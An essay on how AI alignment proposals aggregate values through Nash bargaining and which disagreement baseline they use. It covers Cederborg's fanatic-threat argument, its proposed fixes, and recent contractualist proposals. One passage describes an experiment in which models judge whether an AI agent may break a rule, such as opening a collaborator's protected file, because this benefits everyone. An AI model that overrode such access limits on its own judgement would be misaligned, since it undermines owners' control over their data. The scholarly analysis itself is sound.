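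The same leverage helps people who want to hurt others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. Cederborg grants this so that any remaining problem must come from the bargaining.
2. A tiny number of fanatics sincerely want everyone else, whom they call heretics, to suffer as much as possible. They are not bluffing to get a better deal.
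3. Since the delegates must treat the vote as a lottery, a few votes for the maximum punishment count as a small chance of it.
4. The fanatics would trade this small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
5. Most heretics would also prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one.
6. Both sides' delegates therefore do best by voting for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

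The lesser punishment can still be horrific, because the argument only requires that the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds that a heretic cares about and torments each of them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

In the ten-person case, if a lottery picks who decides, each of the nine has a 90 percent chance of the good future and a 10 percent chance of severe harm, worth 0.9 − 100 = −99.1. The lottery is worth 0.1 to the fanatic. Compared with the lottery, certain mild harm gives each of the nine a gain of 89.1 and the fanatic a gain of 0.4. This is the Nash solution because moving probability to either of the other outcomes lowers the sum of the logs of these gains. Moving 1 percentage point from mild harm to the good future raises the nine's part of the sum by about 0.0111 in total and lowers the fanatic's by about 0.0125. Moving it to severe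 harm lowers the sum much more.

Steps 4 and 5 show only that a deal exists, and the heretics might get away with offering less. In the ten-person case, a 20 percent chance of mild harm would already match what the fanatic expects from the lottery. How much more the fanatics get under the Nash solution depends on how many they are and how terrible the threatened harm is. If fanatics are a fraction φ of the people, the probability of mild harm is

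2φ + 89φ²

up to a maximum of 1. With 1 percent fanatics it is 2.9 percent, compared with 0.09 percent when the baseline is the status quo.

The number 89 grows in proportion to how bad severe harm is. One fanatic among 8 billion people could secure mild harm for everyone if the others valued severe harm at about −7 × 10²⁰. If nobody's utility can fall that low, there is a reason to doubt that a handful of fanatics could dominate a Nash bargain. That reason is not available to someone who thinks that twice as much torment is always twice as bad, given how much torment a powerful AI could cause.

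Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on the Arbital entry, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". In his example, 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the other 99 percent, so they would agree to a future that contained nothing for them, and Yudkowsky concludes that the 1 percent could take everything.

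In his example, the Nash solution would not give the 1 percent everything. If they value control of all resources half as much as hell, they get about 3 percent. They would get everything only if hell were about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good. But the parliament's delegates don't have to settle on the Nash solution, so this is only partly reassuring.

Critics of Cederborg's argument have replied that real fanatics are rare, and that they would stop wanting eternal torment for others if they learned more and thought longer. They also note that future minds might be able to enjoy happiness as intense as their suffering, which would remove the fanatic's extra leverage. If the nine valued the three futures at 1, 0 and −1, the lottery would be worth 0.8 to each of them, and no deal could improve on it for both sides. The fanatic's influence would then match their one vote in ten. The reply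 about rarity is weaker, because the number of fanatics needed falls as the possible harm grows. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the largest advantage goes to whoever wants to hurt others most.

Cederborg also explains why Bostrom's original idea seemed safe. It applied to one person's moral theories, which rarely call for harming one another, whereas among billions of people some will certainly want to harm others.

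### Which preferences about other people should count

Cederborg's remedy in the 2023 post changes the utilities but not the baseline. The AI would count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI counting it. In the ten-person case, the fanatic's wish to punish no longer counts, so the fanatic has no reason to vote for severe harm, and the other nine don't have to make concessions to prevent it.

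Cederborg's rule and Kosoy's repair solve the same problem. Kosoy's repair excludes hostile preferences only in the first round. In the second, they can bring about only what their target agrees to. Cederborg's rule excludes them throughout unless the target approves.

Concern for a person's well-being and preferences "about" other people are both hard to define. An inquisitor who believes that pain saves souls might describe torture as concern for the victim's well-being. Someone who wants to flood a valley has a preference about water, but the flood matters a great deal to the people who live there, and a designer would have to decide whether the preference is also "about" them.

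Cederborg thinks any safe design of this kind must give each person influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, though this alone would not make a design safe. In his 2025 post, he argues that an AI that simply does what a group wants cannot give people this influence.

Removing the lottery without such a rule creates a different danger. If the AI always picks the option that would beat every other option in a majority vote, a bloc of 51 percent that agrees on everything can impose any outcome on the rest. Even a faint wish to see the other 49 percent suffer would be enough, because the majority risks nothing by acting on it.

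Adding up utilities instead of multiplying gains avoids the need for a disagreement point, but Cederborg shows that one common way of making people's utilities comparable fails too. It rescales each person's utility to have the same variance over all the options. Suppose Bob values only one option and considers all the others equally worthless. With 10²⁴ options, his favorite is worth 10¹² standard deviations more to him than any other. Eight billion people whose utilities each span a more ordinary few standard deviations could not outvote him.

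### No AI at all

Another proposed patch keeps the lottery but limits the delegates to actions that leave nobody worse off than if the AI did not exist. This rules out threats of torture, since torture makes its victims worse off. Cederborg argues in the 2025 post that the patch fails because, with billions of people, no action meets the condition.

His argument works with only two people. Suppose Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who objects to punishment. Dave is worse off than with no AI if the AI punishes him, and Bob is worse off by his own values if it doesn't. No option satisfies both, so the delegates have no options to vote on.

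Bob's objection need not be absolute to block agreement. In the last row of the table, the fanatic values a world without AI at 0.2, and so would accept only a plan with at least a 40 percent chance of mild harm. The nine would accept at most a 1 in 11 chance. Agreement is possible only if the fanatic values the world without AI at no more than 1/22. Adding more people to the nine would not help, because one person's veto is just as strong in a larger group, but under the random dictator baseline a lone fanatic's vote would carry less weight.

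One critic answered that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, so there should be deals that benefit both. If the AI could make twenty cakes, for example, a fanatic who disliked heretics having cake might let each heretic have one in return for a large enough share. This works for people who would accept compensation. Cederborg replied that Bob would not, because he objects to who is in charge and not to how much anyone gets, and that among billions of people somebody will think as Bob does.

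The critic then suggested a baseline in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could no longer complain that the AI exists, because it exists in the baseline too. Cederborg answered with a second version of Bob, who thinks an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything and is therefore harmless, but who is still outraged by any active AI that spares heretics. The critic found this version less convincing but accepted that such constraints make a deal unlikely.

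The strength of the argument depends on what counts as a loss. When economists say that a policy leaves nobody worse off, they usually don't count the displeasure some people feel at their neighbors' happiness. If a designer counts only what happens in each person's own life, Bob loses nothing and has no veto. But that restriction determines which preferences count, as do Cederborg's rule and Kosoy's first round.

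### What recent proposals say about the baseline

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that advanced AI should reflect everyone's values, partly because this would keep a single wrong moral theory from taking control and destroying everything of value. In the discussion that followed, he described his method as something like Nash bargaining, leaving out some details. Each person rates outcomes from 1 to 10, and the system picks the outcome with the largest product of ratings.

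Multiplying the ratings puts the baseline at zero, one point below the rating each person gives their worst outcome. In the ten-person case, if ratings are proportional to utility, each of the nine rates severe harm 1, mild harm 9.9 and the good future 10. The fanatic rates the good future 1, mild harm 5.5 and severe harm 10. Mild harm therefore wins, with a product about five times that of the good future. If severe harm had not been listed, mild harm would have been the worst outcome for the nine, and each would have rated it 1. The good future would then have won, with a product 10⁸ times that of mild harm. Using ratings therefore brings back a problem with worst-case baselines, which is that an outcome that won't be chosen can determine which of the others wins.

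A participant who had worked on a bargaining model for moral views replied that the results depended heavily on the default. People who think nobody should be born will resist almost any deal if the default is no future at all, and people who like the present can do so if the default is that things continue as they are. The earlier example of the global and local worldviews came from the same exchange.

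John agreed that defaults are a problem but said he had not thought much about them. He expected that any solution would have to sacrifice somebody's interests or some desirable property. He cared more about the extra weight that the Nash product gives to people who are doing badly than about guaranteeing that everyone gains.

A designer who stops guaranteeing everyone at least their baseline removes individual vetoes, but still has to choose a baseline for the Nash product. Every factor in the product must be positive, so allowing outcomes that leave some people below the original baseline means lowering it until nobody is below it, which moves it towards the worst case.

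*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should make the decisions that the affected people would agree to, using shortcuts when working out the agreement would take too many resources. It defines the ideal agreement as the one with the largest Nash product of gains "relative to a non-cooperative baseline", but doesn't specify that baseline. It also says that an agreement should leave each person better off than their best outside option. That option can differ from the non-cooperative baseline, and it should usually set a minimum on each person's payoff rather than serve as the disagreement point.

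Their system chooses a method of reasoning, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, by maximizing the expected Nash product minus a penalty for the computation the method uses. Subtracting this penalty makes the choice depend on units again. If the system counted one person's gains in cents instead of dollars, the product would grow a hundredfold while the penalty stayed the same. The system could then choose a method that uses more computation for the same decision.

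In their main experiment, Levine and colleagues gave four language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, such as opening a research collaborator's protected file when nobody can reach them. Models that had to simulate a negotiation between the affected people got nearly all the cases right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to follow rules did well only when the rule gave the right answer, and models told to choose between the two methods came out in between. Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with their view of what people would accept.

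The experiment also doesn't test the choice of baseline, which can matter in a case like the file. Suppose opening it would be worth 5 to the person asking and 2 to the owner, after subtracting the loss of privacy. If the baseline is that the file stays closed, both gain and the AI may open it. If the two could also trade favors of equal value to both, the Nash solution would split the total gain of 7 into 3.5 each, so the owner could claim a favor worth 1.5.

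One possible baseline is what would happen if each side acted only for itself. If only the rule stops the AI from opening the file, the AI opens it in that baseline. The baseline then already includes the gains of 5 and 2, so the owner can claim nothing. An AI that simulates negotiations therefore needs instructions on whether people's existing rights still hold when the simulated talks fail.
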